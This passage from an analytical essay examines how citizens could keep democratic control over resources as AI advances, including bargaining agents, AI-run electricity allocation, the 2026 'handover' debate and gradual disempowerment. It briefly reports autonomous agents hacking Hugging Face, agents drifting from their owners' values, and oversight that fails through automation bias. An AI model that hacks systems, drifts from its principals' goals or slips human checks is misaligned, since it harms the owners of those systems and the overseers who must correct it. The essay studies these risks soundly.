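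The people who eat the food have no shares, and the charity chose the formula that measures need. A government that gave citizens resource budgets would also have to choose a formula, so voters would still face one large collective decision.

### Equal points compared with markets

The simplest formula gives everyone the same. Song works out what that costs when people's needs differ. Suppose a public body owns a resource and people can get it only with points that they cannot sell. Each person then receives:

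s = (B / total points) × S

Here B is the person's points, S is the total supply and s is the amount the person receives. People with equal points therefore receive equal amounts. Song measures a person's benefit as β × log(s), where β is the strength of their need, and proves that total benefit is highest only if points are proportional to need.

In a simple example, two neighbours share 100 units of electricity. Ada runs medical equipment at home and has a β of 3, while Ben has a β of 1. The best split gives Ada 75 units and Ben 25, but equal points give them 50 each. By Song's formula, the loss is 4 × (0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5), or about 0.52. With equal points, the pair would need 114 units to benefit as much as they would from 100 units shared by need.

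Now suppose they buy the electricity with money. If each gives all other goods a weight of 1, Ada spends three-quarters of her money on electricity and Ben spends half of his.

| Rule | Ada's units | Ben's units | Supply needed to match 100 units shared by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in proportion to need | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Market, equal money | 60 | 40 | 105 |
| Equal points | 50 | 50 | 114 |
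| Market, Ben has nine times Ada's money | 14 | 86 | 255 |

A market works better than equal points when the neighbours have equal money, because Ada can show how much she needs electricity by giving up other things. It works far worse when Ben is much richer. Points that people cannot sell protect Ada from Ben's wealth, but they also stop her from buying some of his units at a price they would both welcome.

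Giving Ada more points would solve the problem if everyone knew her needs. But if people could get more points by reporting greater need, Ben would have a reason to exaggerate. Song notes that people would then need some further incentive to report honestly. Feeding America largely avoids such exaggeration by basing budgets on estimates of local poverty instead of food banks' own claims. A city could similarly require a doctor's certificate for extra electricity, though people would then have to disclose their illnesses.

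### Universal shares of compute

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's compute to use, resell or donate to cancer research, TechSpot reported. His 2025 essay *Three Observations* raises the possibility of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, but also suggests that making AI cheaper might be enough.

Later that year, Altman gave figures for what he called a crazy idea, as Moneywise reported in *Sam Altman wants 'universal extreme wealth' for all Americans*. If AI systems produced 20 quintillion tokens a year (fragments of text often shorter than a word), ordinary markets would allocate 12 quintillion, and the world's 8 billion people would share the other 8 quintillion equally. Each person would get 1 billion tokens to use, sell or pool with others.

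A billion tokens a year is roughly 2 million words a day, far more than anyone could read. An AI agent working in the background could use that many tokens. But people differ in how much AI they want. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* reports that a typical power user uses seven times as much compute as a typical user. If one person in ten were a power user who used 7 units and the rest used 1 unit each, the average would be 1.6 units. An equal share would leave nine people with 0.6 units each to spare and the tenth 5.4 units short.

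The tenth person might be someone like the journalist James O'Malley, who has run out of tokens so often that he has thought of asking for more for Christmas. *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026) argues that the political left should campaign for wider access.

Many recipients would therefore sell, and poor recipients might have to sell tokens they could use. If a million tokens sold for $1, a full allotment of a billion would be worth $1,000, and a family short of food would have good reason to sell. The scheme would then work much like a cash dividend, except that its value would depend on the price of AI. If that price halved every six months, the same allotment would be worth $62.50 after two years. Altman's version offers some protection, because people would share a fixed 40 per cent of all tokens, so their allotments would grow with total output.

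A ban on resale would keep the tokens in recipients' hands but waste many of them. Pooling looks more promising as a form of control. A patients' group could ask its members to donate tokens for research into a neglected disease. A data centre's neighbours cannot use zoning to get such research done. But a million people who pooled all their tokens would direct only one token in 20,000.

Token holders would decide what to ask the machines, but the owners would still choose where to build data centres, which models to run and when to change the terms. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) cites an estimate that a few very large technology companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute. Goodman argues that widely shared access to AI will not give people power while so few companies control the hardware.

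Altman's plans have varied. At an infrastructure conference in March 2026, transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he described intelligence as a utility that people would buy on a meter. In April he said he believed less strongly in a universal basic income than he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now favoured collective ownership, whether of compute, company shares or something else. The writer Nicolle Weeks, who quotes this remark, objects that true redistribution requires public legislation and progressive taxes.

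### Krier's bargaining agents

Giving people their own budgets doesn't stop their neighbours' noise or fumes. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle such conflicts privately if bargaining were inexpensive. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce the deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier suggests that personal AI agents could do this work for almost nothing. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

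Each agent would learn its owner's preferences in detail, such as a tolerance for loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. If a child on a street had asthma, residents' agents could charge diesel lorries a "clean air fee", and a lorry's agent would either pay it or choose another route. A developer wanting to build something ugly would have to find a price that every homeowner accepted. Ten thousand residents near a factory could instantly form a coalition and name one price for its extra pollution.

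Krier would not put a price on everything. He wants the state to enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks, and communities to make important decisions by equal votes. He gives neighbourhood character as an example of such a decision, but then has the developer settle it by payment. The choice between voting and payment would often determine the result.

### Who holds the right at the start

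Suppose Ben wants to run a noisy saw on Sunday mornings. Sawing then is worth $30 a week to him, and quiet is worth $50 a week to Ada. Their agents can find any deal that benefits both, but they first need to know whether Ada has a right to quiet or Ben has a right to make noise.

| Who holds the right | What Ada can afford | Deal | Sunday mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | $50 | none, because Ben will not pay $50 | quiet |
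| Ben | $50 | Ada pays Ben about $40 | quiet |
| Ada | $20 | none, if she still wants at least $50 | quiet |
| Ben | $20 | none, because Ben wants at least $30 | noisy |

When Ada has enough money, she gets quiet whoever holds the right at first, as we would expect from Coase's argument, but she pays $40 a week for it if Ben holds the right. When she is poor, whether she gets any quiet depends on who holds the right at first. Poverty could also lower the price at which she would sell the right. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash immediately and so sells a rich factory the right to pollute.

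Krier accepts that the starting rights are a collective choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them. Starting there is reasonable for noise and smoke, but less neutral for land and minerals, where existing rights reflect who already owns most of them. Citizens would also need a way to revise the rights as technology changed, since a rule written for one data centre might work badly for a thousand.

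Equal budgets would help Ada more than an excellent agent would. If the neighbours bargained with equal numbers of points that they could spend only on local disputes, Ben's wealth would give him no advantage. Krier suggests giving everyone basic compute credits, which would pay for a capable agent. But even with an exact estimate of how much Ada wanted quiet, her agent would have only $20 to offer.

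### Exaggerated claims

Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners, and nine would accept $10,000 each while the tenth would accept $50,000. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the minimum they would accept and software turns these minimums into a single offer. If the deal succeeds, every owner receives the same price. He therefore argues that exaggerating a minimum can prevent the deal but cannot increase anyone's payment.

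That is true of the first nine owners but not necessarily of the tenth. If everyone must agree to one price, it has to be at least $50,000 each, or $500,000 in all. A developer willing to pay $800,000 would still accept if the tenth owner claimed to need $75,000, and every owner would gain $25,000 from the lie. If the developer named a fixed price first, owners would have no reason to lie, but an offer of $40,000 each would fail even though their true minimums total only $140,000.

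Krier also suggests taxing people on the value they claim. At 1 per cent a year, an owner who says a house is worth $10 million would pay $100,000. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalise people who are sincerely attached to their homes. Rich owners could also afford to keep refusing long after poor ones gave in.

Under his other safeguard, a group that vetoes a project must compensate everyone who loses from the veto. If the host town in the last section's example refused the data centre, it would owe the other 99 towns $1 million each, or $99 million in total. Few towns could afford that, so the rule would largely abolish the veto that supporters of local consent want to protect.

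Making bargaining easier might also encourage more false claims. One reader of Krier's essay points out that AI has already made it easy to flood employers with tailored job applications, and that the effort a person puts into something can be a useful sign of how much they want it. If complaining about noise took no effort and might bring a payment, everyone on Ada's street would have a reason to have their agent say they were a light sleeper, even if they weren't.

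### Unequal and unreliable agents

Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and notes that a billionaire's phone works no better than anyone else's. Public vouchers could buy agents for people who still could not afford one. A reader objects, in a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, that the rich would have better agents, and that agents might differ in intelligence far more than people do.

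The comparison with phones is weak because a buyer can pay an AI system to think for longer. At the March conference, Altman predicted that AI systems would someday spend billions of dollars on a single problem. Extra thinking would make little difference in a dispute about a saw, where both agents could find the obvious deal, but it could matter a great deal in a complicated contract for a region's water, where one side might spot a loophole the other missed. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, also predicts that results will depend on the agents' capability and on whether they work within one company's platform or across several.

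Even equally capable agents might serve their owners badly. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that, in tests, small changes to the wording of shareholder proposals easily reversed an AI system's voting recommendations. In other experiments, agents' stated values shifted as they worked, and those given more repetitive tasks more often adopted the persona of an aggrieved Marxist. An agent that negotiated over parking all day might not keep its owner's priorities.

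AI companies also control the systems the agents run on. *Building Political Superintelligence* asks what would happen if someone told an agent to file a complaint against the company that made its model. The conflict of interest would be greater if that company wanted to build a data centre near the agent's users, because its own product would be negotiating for them. The essay calls for a duty of loyalty to the user, backed by technical checks that would reveal a breach.

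Such checks might catch a company that interfered, but Ada would still have to notice when her agent had misunderstood her. She could read a developer's offer for her street and overrule the agent, but she couldn't review thousands of small payments a day for noise, fumes and parking. For most of those, the agent's guess about what she wanted would be final.

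## Whether AI systems should make allocation decisions

A person whose AI agent settles thousands of small payments a day has already delegated some allocation decisions. A region could delegate much larger decisions by letting an AI system divide its electricity or water within limits that people set. People could in principle change the limits or replace the system, but how much control they kept would depend on whether they could do so in practice.

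### The case for delegation

Bad allocation decisions can kill people. In February 2021, power plants failed across Texas during a severe cold spell, and the grid operator ordered utilities to cut 20,000 megawatts of demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and the state later linked 246 deaths to the storm. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and North American Electric Reliability Corporation, 2021) explains that utilities cut power to some gas facilities that fuelled power stations, because most of the facilities' owners had not registered them as critical, and that this made the shortage worse.

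An AI system that tracked every gas compressor and power line might have avoided this mistake, and could have compared millions of possible cuts in the time an operator took to study one. Better forecasts would also help, because operators who expect a cold spell can charge batteries and fill reservoirs beforehand. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) found that Google DeepMind's AI model beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

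AI systems can also be more consistent than human officials. Two tired officials might treat similar hospitals differently. Engineers can test an AI system on thousands of simulated shortages before it is used in a real one. But a consistent system will repeat any mistake wherever it is used.

Suppose 30 people would die in a cold spell under an official's plan and 20 under an AI system's. Anyone who insisted on the official's plan would have to explain why human control was worth ten lives. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, the Axios journalist Madison Mills (2026) reports that supporters of delegation similarly argue that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that autonomous cars are safer. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, have already found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than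 human drivers over comparable distances.

Nearly everyone agrees that a self-driving car should reach its destination without hurting anyone, but people agree much less about who should lose power in a shortage. They might all want to prevent deaths and still disagree about whether to close a factory so that thousands of flats can stay warm.

### Amodei's scenario

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers how people might receive resources once machines do most of the work. One possibility he describes is an economy of AI systems that "give out resources" to people based on what the systems think "makes sense to reward in humans", with those judgements ultimately derived from human values. He warns that this and the other possibilities he raises could all have many problems.

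Human values would not determine how such a system should work. Most people value both caring for relatives and studying science, but they would disagree about how much electricity an hour of each should earn. If the AI systems gave three times as much electricity for care, some people would give up studying. The systems would then influence how people lived as well as divide goods among them.

*All Watched Over*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, compares the machines in this scenario to parents who provide for their children and decide how to reward or punish them. The researcher considers this close to a benevolent dictatorship and argues that even a model with an excellent personality cannot replace the democratic process.

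One reader replied that people might give up control anyway, because AI systems would make better decisions. The reader imagined an economy that used 99 per cent of its resources for growth and gave people the other 1 per cent, but no say in where or how it expanded. In a large enough economy, 1 per cent could make everyone rich, so the objection is about control rather than income. The researcher answered that people can choose how much independence to give AI systems and what goals to pursue.

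### The dispute of November 2026

The idea of letting AI take charge became a public controversy in autumn 2026. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported him as saying that people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI company who did not want people to be ruled by a benevolent AI but saw no other option after superintelligence.

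On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman had called it "a terrible sales pitch" to ask people to lose all agency, control and voice in return for a cure for cancer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

Three days after Wang's post, Axios published the article about Anthropic. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees broadly agreed that people would one day safely entrust authority to superintelligent systems, and that this would often be the right thing to do. Mills also wrote that Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and that he had also spoken of many cases where people would want to stay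 in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes handing government over to AI but takes a more nuanced view of automating particular tasks. Amodei thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

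Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report. Commentators disagreed about Amodei's reply. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders gave reason to doubt it. The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, because some employees could favour a handover even if their chief executive did not.

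Amodei's distinction is useful, but allocation decisions do not fit neatly on either side of it. Dividing a region's electricity is a technical task that also determines who stays warm. A government could automate the water supply, then the grid, then the choice of sites for new power stations, and treat each step as a separate task. Its citizens might lose most of their control over physical resources without anyone proposing government by AI.

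Mowshowitz also doubts that AI companies opposed to a handover have a workable alternative. The only one he knows of that would be better than a handover is to avoid building superintelligent AI. OpenAI's leaders had moved some way towards that position a few days before he wrote. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman call for AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each increase.

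On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Human control of AI would not by itself give citizens democratic control. If a company's directors had complete command of the AI that ran a region's grid, the region's residents might still have no say.

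### Contested values

The economist Maximilian Kasy defines AI as building autonomous systems that maximise some notion of reward, and points out that people have differing interests and unequal power. Someone therefore has to choose the reward, and that choice can go unnoticed in a technical detail.

The United Kingdom has used a formula to allocate most livers from deceased donors since 2018. For each patient, it estimates survival over the next five years with and without a transplant, and it ranks patients by the difference. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (Narayanan et al., 2024) explains that the five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage.

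| Patient | Survival without transplant | Survival with transplant | Benefit within five years | Full benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 | 3 years | 40 years | 2 years | 37 years |
| Aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 4 years | 11 years |

The older patient gets the liver under the five-year limit, but the younger one would get it if the formula counted every year gained. Some people would favour the older patient in any case, because that patient would die sooner without a transplant. More accurate predictions of survival would not settle this disagreement.

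### Legitimacy and accountability

AI might still help people find rules that they like. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment by Koster and colleagues at DeepMind in which players chose how many of their coins to put into a common fund, which was then divided under different rules. Researchers had designed three of the rules to reflect familiar economic systems, and an AI system had designed the fourth. The AI's rule won a majority of the players' votes against each of the others. This is encouraging, but the players had only small sums at stake. They could also try the rules and vote on them, which people could not do if an AI system chose the rule and imposed it.

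Citizens might reject even good decisions if they had no part in them. In the opinion piece *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that legitimacy becomes scarce once machines make competent judgement abundant. In this account, a community will accept only so much delegated judgement before it stops treating an institution's decisions as authoritative. Lovén suggests measuring this by how many people dissent, or choose a human-only service when they can. Households that share a grid cannot choose a separate one run by people, so a region would have to measure acceptance through complaints and elections.

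Accountability also requires someone who can answer for a decision and face consequences. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that scored their applications for risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. An AI system cannot be held accountable in this way, so the law would have to make a minister or company answer for its decisions.

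An official who checks an AI system's decisions would need real power over the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do the checking the policies expect. Green warns that these policies can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame to the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

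### Losing the ability to take decisions back

Citizens could keep the legal right to overrule an AI system and still lose the ability to do without it. Suppose a grid company has 40 people who can run the network by hand and needs at least 12. If a tenth of them leave each year and nobody replaces them, the company will have too few in the twelfth year, and the AI system will have become irreplaceable without voters ever deciding that it should.

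Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the think tank RAND, worries about losses of this kind. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how AI could erode human agency over time. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there might be no clear moment when people lose that agency.

An AI system's decisions about physical resources are harder to reverse than its budget plans. A council can cancel a budget plan the next morning, but it cannot quickly restore a forest that the system's contractors have cleared.

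### What human control could consist of

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their definition excludes goals that would come about without any action, so nobody controls the sunrise. They argue that control has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later.
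- They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of each part of the system must fit the goals of the whole.

On this definition, people do not always need to control the AI. Residents who want warm homes and reliably get them have some control, even if none of them understands the software. They can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance if an AI system fails after staff have forgotten how to work without it. Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to who has it and at what level, so a grid company may have control when its customers do not.

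Democratic control requires that citizens be able to change or reverse allocation decisions, as well as get good results from them. They or their representatives could do this by setting the goals, approving any commitment that is very large or hard to undo, paying independent auditors to check the results, and dismissing the AI system or its operator.

Each method of overseeing an AI system needs resources of its own. If a system made 10,000 decisions a day and referred 1 per cent of them to an official, the official would have less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Giving each decision half an hour would take seven officials. The threshold for requiring approval therefore has to be high enough that officials have time to think about each decision.

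Random audits are better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions were bad, a random sample of 100 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If one in 1,000 were bad, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Auditors would have to examine every decision with severe consequences, because a sample would probably miss a single disastrous one.

### A regional electricity shortage

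Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts on a winter evening. Homes use 450, factories 250, data centres 200, and hospitals and other essential services 100. A power line fails, leaving 800 megawatts.

An AI system could find the best response almost at once if it were given a definition of "best". Different goals would lead to different responses, even with the same forecasts and engineering. If the goal were to lose as little income as possible, the system might cut 200 megawatts from homes, because households earn no income from heating. If the goal were to protect homes, it could switch off every data centre. If every group except the essential services had to lose the same share of its supply, that share would be about 22 per cent.

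The region's residents could keep the most important decisions without having to control every switch.

| Decision | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which users to protect first | months before winter | elected regional council, after public debate |
| What to disconnect to stop the whole grid collapsing | seconds | AI system, in the council's order of priority |
| How to rotate power cuts among districts | minutes | AI system, with no home off for more than two hours |
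| Whether to leave an aluminium smelter off for so long that it is damaged | a few hours | human duty officer |
| Whether to drain a reservoir that farms need in summer | a day or two | regional council |
| Whether to keep the AI system | after the shortage | regional council, using an independent audit |

The smelter can stop safely for an hour or two, but after about four or five hours the metal starts to solidify in its cells, and repairs could take months. The AI system should therefore warn the duty officer early, and it needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. Restoring the smelter's power and extending the cuts to homes would be easier to reverse than ruining the smelter, but it could endanger people who are elderly or ill. The council would also have to set this rule in advance.

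The officer's choice would mean little if the AI system offered only two plans, one of them obviously terrible. Officials would need to be able to ask for other plans, or get them from a second system supplied by a different company. They would also need electricity meters that the first system did not run, since otherwise it could be the only source of evidence about its own mistakes.

Written limits may not be enough either. In July 2026, autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The region could protect its hospitals with switches that the AI system could not operate. It could also practise running the grid without the system for a few days each year. If this caused blackouts, the council would know that it had little practical ability to dismiss the system.

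### How often people correct faulty advice

Experiments suggest that people often accept bad advice from machines. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave volunteers reasoning problems and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to give some wrong answers. Compared with people who had no chatbot, volunteers' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Payment for correct answers and immediate feedback made them more willing to overrule it, but many still followed bad advice.

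Experts do better, but not well enough for their approval to be a reliable safeguard. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions they were told came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
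| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The researchers planted far more errors than a good AI system would make, so these figures do not measure how often patients would be harmed. Fewer errors might even make people less alert, because an official who has approved 500 sound plans has little reason to suspect the next one. The duty officer in the electricity example would also work under time pressure and might never find out whether another plan would have been better.

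People can also overrule machines when they shouldn't. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

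Asking officials to approve every decision could therefore lead to deaths without giving citizens much control. Officials are more useful where they have information the machine lacks, or where the decision depends on values. A duty officer is unlikely to improve a forecast of demand at 8 p.m., but can still say that the region is unwilling to sacrifice the smelter. The region could test whether officials catch technical errors by planting mistakes in the decisions they review. If officials missed most of them, the region would need a different safeguard.

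### Who would still understand the system

Voters also need some understanding of how their region works in order to judge the people who set the goals. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people acquire much of this understanding through their jobs. In a port, for example, a customs specialist knows the inspection rules, while a coordinator knows how inspections, berths and railways fit together and so can better judge a plan to expand the port. When voters judge policies more accurately, candidates have a stronger reason to design good ones.

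The effect of AI depends on which jobs it replaces. As an illustration, suppose 20 per cent of workers are coordinators, who score 8 out of 10 for understanding the whole system, and the rest are specialists, who score 2. Suppose also that AI replaces a tenth of all labour and the displaced workers move into the remaining jobs.

| Work that AI replaces | Coordinators | Specialists | Average understanding |
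|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 3.2 |
| Specialist work | 22% | 78% | 3.3 |
| Coordination | 11% | 89% | 2.7 |

Output is the same in the second and third cases, but voters understand less in the third. Bonomi proves that firms may choose to automate coordination for a very small gain in output, even when automating specialist work would leave society better off, because they don't have to pay for the damage to voters' understanding.

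Allocating a region's electricity is coordination work, so the model is a reason to worry about delegating it to AI, but the evidence for the model is limited. In a Dutch survey, workers answered questions about family policies more accurately when the questions matched what they knew from their jobs. In a European Central Bank survey, people with supervisory or strategic responsibilities knew more about inflation. Both findings are correlations, and neither survey tests whether better-informed voters get better policies.

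Bonomi also considers giving more political power to people who understand more. They might choose better policies overall, but they could also direct more public spending to themselves. The same problem could arise if a region gave more authority to the company that ran its grid. The company would understand the grid better than anyone, but it would also have its own interests.

The model assumes that displaced workers find other jobs. Under full automation, there might be no jobs in which people learn how a port or a grid works. A region could instead pay residents, chosen by lot, to spend a year working beside its AI system and running the grid during the annual exercises. With 50 residents a year, 500 people would have practical experience of the grid after ten years. They could stand for the council or explain to their neighbours what it was voting on.

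## Whether democratic control would last once states do not need workers

Every arrangement for democratic control, including public funds, investment boards, zoning votes and personal budgets, needs a government that counts votes honestly, enforces the result and leaves office when it loses. For example, residents who have spent a year helping to run their region's grid can hold its managers to account only while elections decide who is in charge. Governments have had practical reasons to respect elections because they needed their citizens' taxes, work and military service. Full automation could remove those reasons.

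### Why elites gave up power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the rich elites of nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote, even though those people could then tax them, because the elites feared revolution. Promises could not prevent it, since the elites could take back whatever they had given once unrest faded. The vote was harder to take back, so it served as a guarantee.

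Suppose, using invented numbers, that a revolution would be worth 30 a year to the poor, and that they can credibly threaten to revolt in one year out of four. In such a year the elite can pay them at most 100, and in quiet years it pays nothing. The payments average at most 25 a year, so the poor would do better to revolt. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, which lets them set taxes in quiet years as well. If the poor could threaten revolution every second year, the payments could average up to 50, and the elite could keep its monopoly on power. If a robotic police force made revolution hopeless, the elite would not need to offer payments or votes.

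Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain Britain's extension of the vote differently in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argue that many in the elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to compete by providing public goods, such as sanitation, instead of favours for a few. An elite with that motive might keep elections after automation, but probably only if it still lived in the same cities and drank the same water as everyone else.

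### What automation would remove

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that citizens influence states both deliberately, for example by voting, and without trying, because states cannot function without them. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has been subject to it.

| What citizens supply | How it gives them influence | What full automation would change |
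|---|---|---|
| Taxes | governments gain when citizens prosper, and rely on most people paying willingly | revenue comes from the owners of machines |
| Work | a strike can stop production | machines keep working |
| Soldiers and police | they can refuse orders, and their families live among the public | robots obey whoever controls them |
| Officials | they use judgement when they apply the law | AI systems apply it as instructed |

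Binder compares the result to a petrostate, a country whose government depends on oil income. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their people, and often do. Binder warns that full automation could put every government in that position.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because it is profitable or because those people could threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes workers gains from good schools, fair courts and reliable roads. If machines earned the revenue, a better school would bring the government nothing, and a rival government that spent the same money on data centres would pull ahead. Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be worse than the curse associated with oil wealth. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and people still have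 to extract it.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. A rising share from AI companies would show the curse taking hold. Taxing machines and sharing the proceeds would therefore spread income but also make the government's finances more like Saudi Arabia's.

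In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) warns that a state could become unable to collect taxes at all. Carvalho's example is a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays staff and buys food, and the state taxes each transaction. With capable robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots that farm its land and build its houses, leaving the state no sales or wages to tax. Unlike feudal lords, who needed peasants, stewards and blacksmiths, the family would not need anyone else. Carvalho presents this as an extreme risk, not a forecast. The state could also still tax the family's land, because the family could not hide its estate.

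*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for society to restrain and one too weak to govern. AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side, and citizens would lose control over resources in both cases. A government with automated surveillance could seize a town's water and silence anyone who complained, while a weak government could pass a fair water law but be unable to make a company obey it.

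These arguments explain why rulers might no longer want to share power, but a leader in an existing democracy would also need a way to take it back. Cancelling an election requires the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom would refuse. Robots would not refuse unless someone had designed them to. The army and police may matter more to whether democracy lasts than the tax system does, and a government could automate them long before machines did all other work.

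Better surveillance might also stop protests before they grow. Carvalho cites Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest, and that the technology helped suppress further unrest.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could lose control even if nobody tried to take it, officials were honest and companies bought resources legally. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Meanwhile, companies run largely by AI would compete with households for land, energy and raw materials. If the companies could pay more, households might be unable to afford necessities even while the economy grew quickly.

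Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures on democratic control reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people. People would presumably notice and object, but this influence could make their objections less effective.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the decline. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although past technological upheavals provoked strikes, political movements and new laws. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of powerful AI could similarly cause a political rupture before the technology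 arrives.

The data centre votes of November 2026 support Jedlička's point, since residents organised against AI companies' plans while most people still had jobs. But those residents had courts and councils that answered to voters, and they could have gone on strike. Opposition is much more likely to succeed if it begins while people have these advantages than if it begins after machines have replaced workers.

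### Power that does not depend on work

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, and that redistribution would be easier while democracy lasted. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn so that they have a reason to work hard and start businesses. Governments would no longer need to do this once machines did the work. Voters also tend to see income from inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so they might accept much higher taxes on it.

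Pensioners provide some support for this view. Most of them no longer work, yet governments in rich democracies find it very hard to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. However, working people count those votes and serve in the army and police. A society that needed nobody's work would have to protect elections in some other way.

Trammell and Patel suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. Advanced technology might spread destructive power widely even as it made workers unnecessary. They compare democratic power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people started going to the gym instead of returning to the fields. Societies could similarly find a deliberate way to give citizens enough power to demand a say.

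They do not describe what the political equivalent of a gym would be. Giving everyone the means to wreck a power station would be a bad way to decide where to build one, because a group willing to use those means would have more influence than a peaceful majority. Dividing the authority to command the machines would be safer. For example, an army's robots could require approval from both parliament and a separately elected council before acting inside the country. This would protect citizens only if independent engineers could confirm that the robots had no hidden way around the rule.

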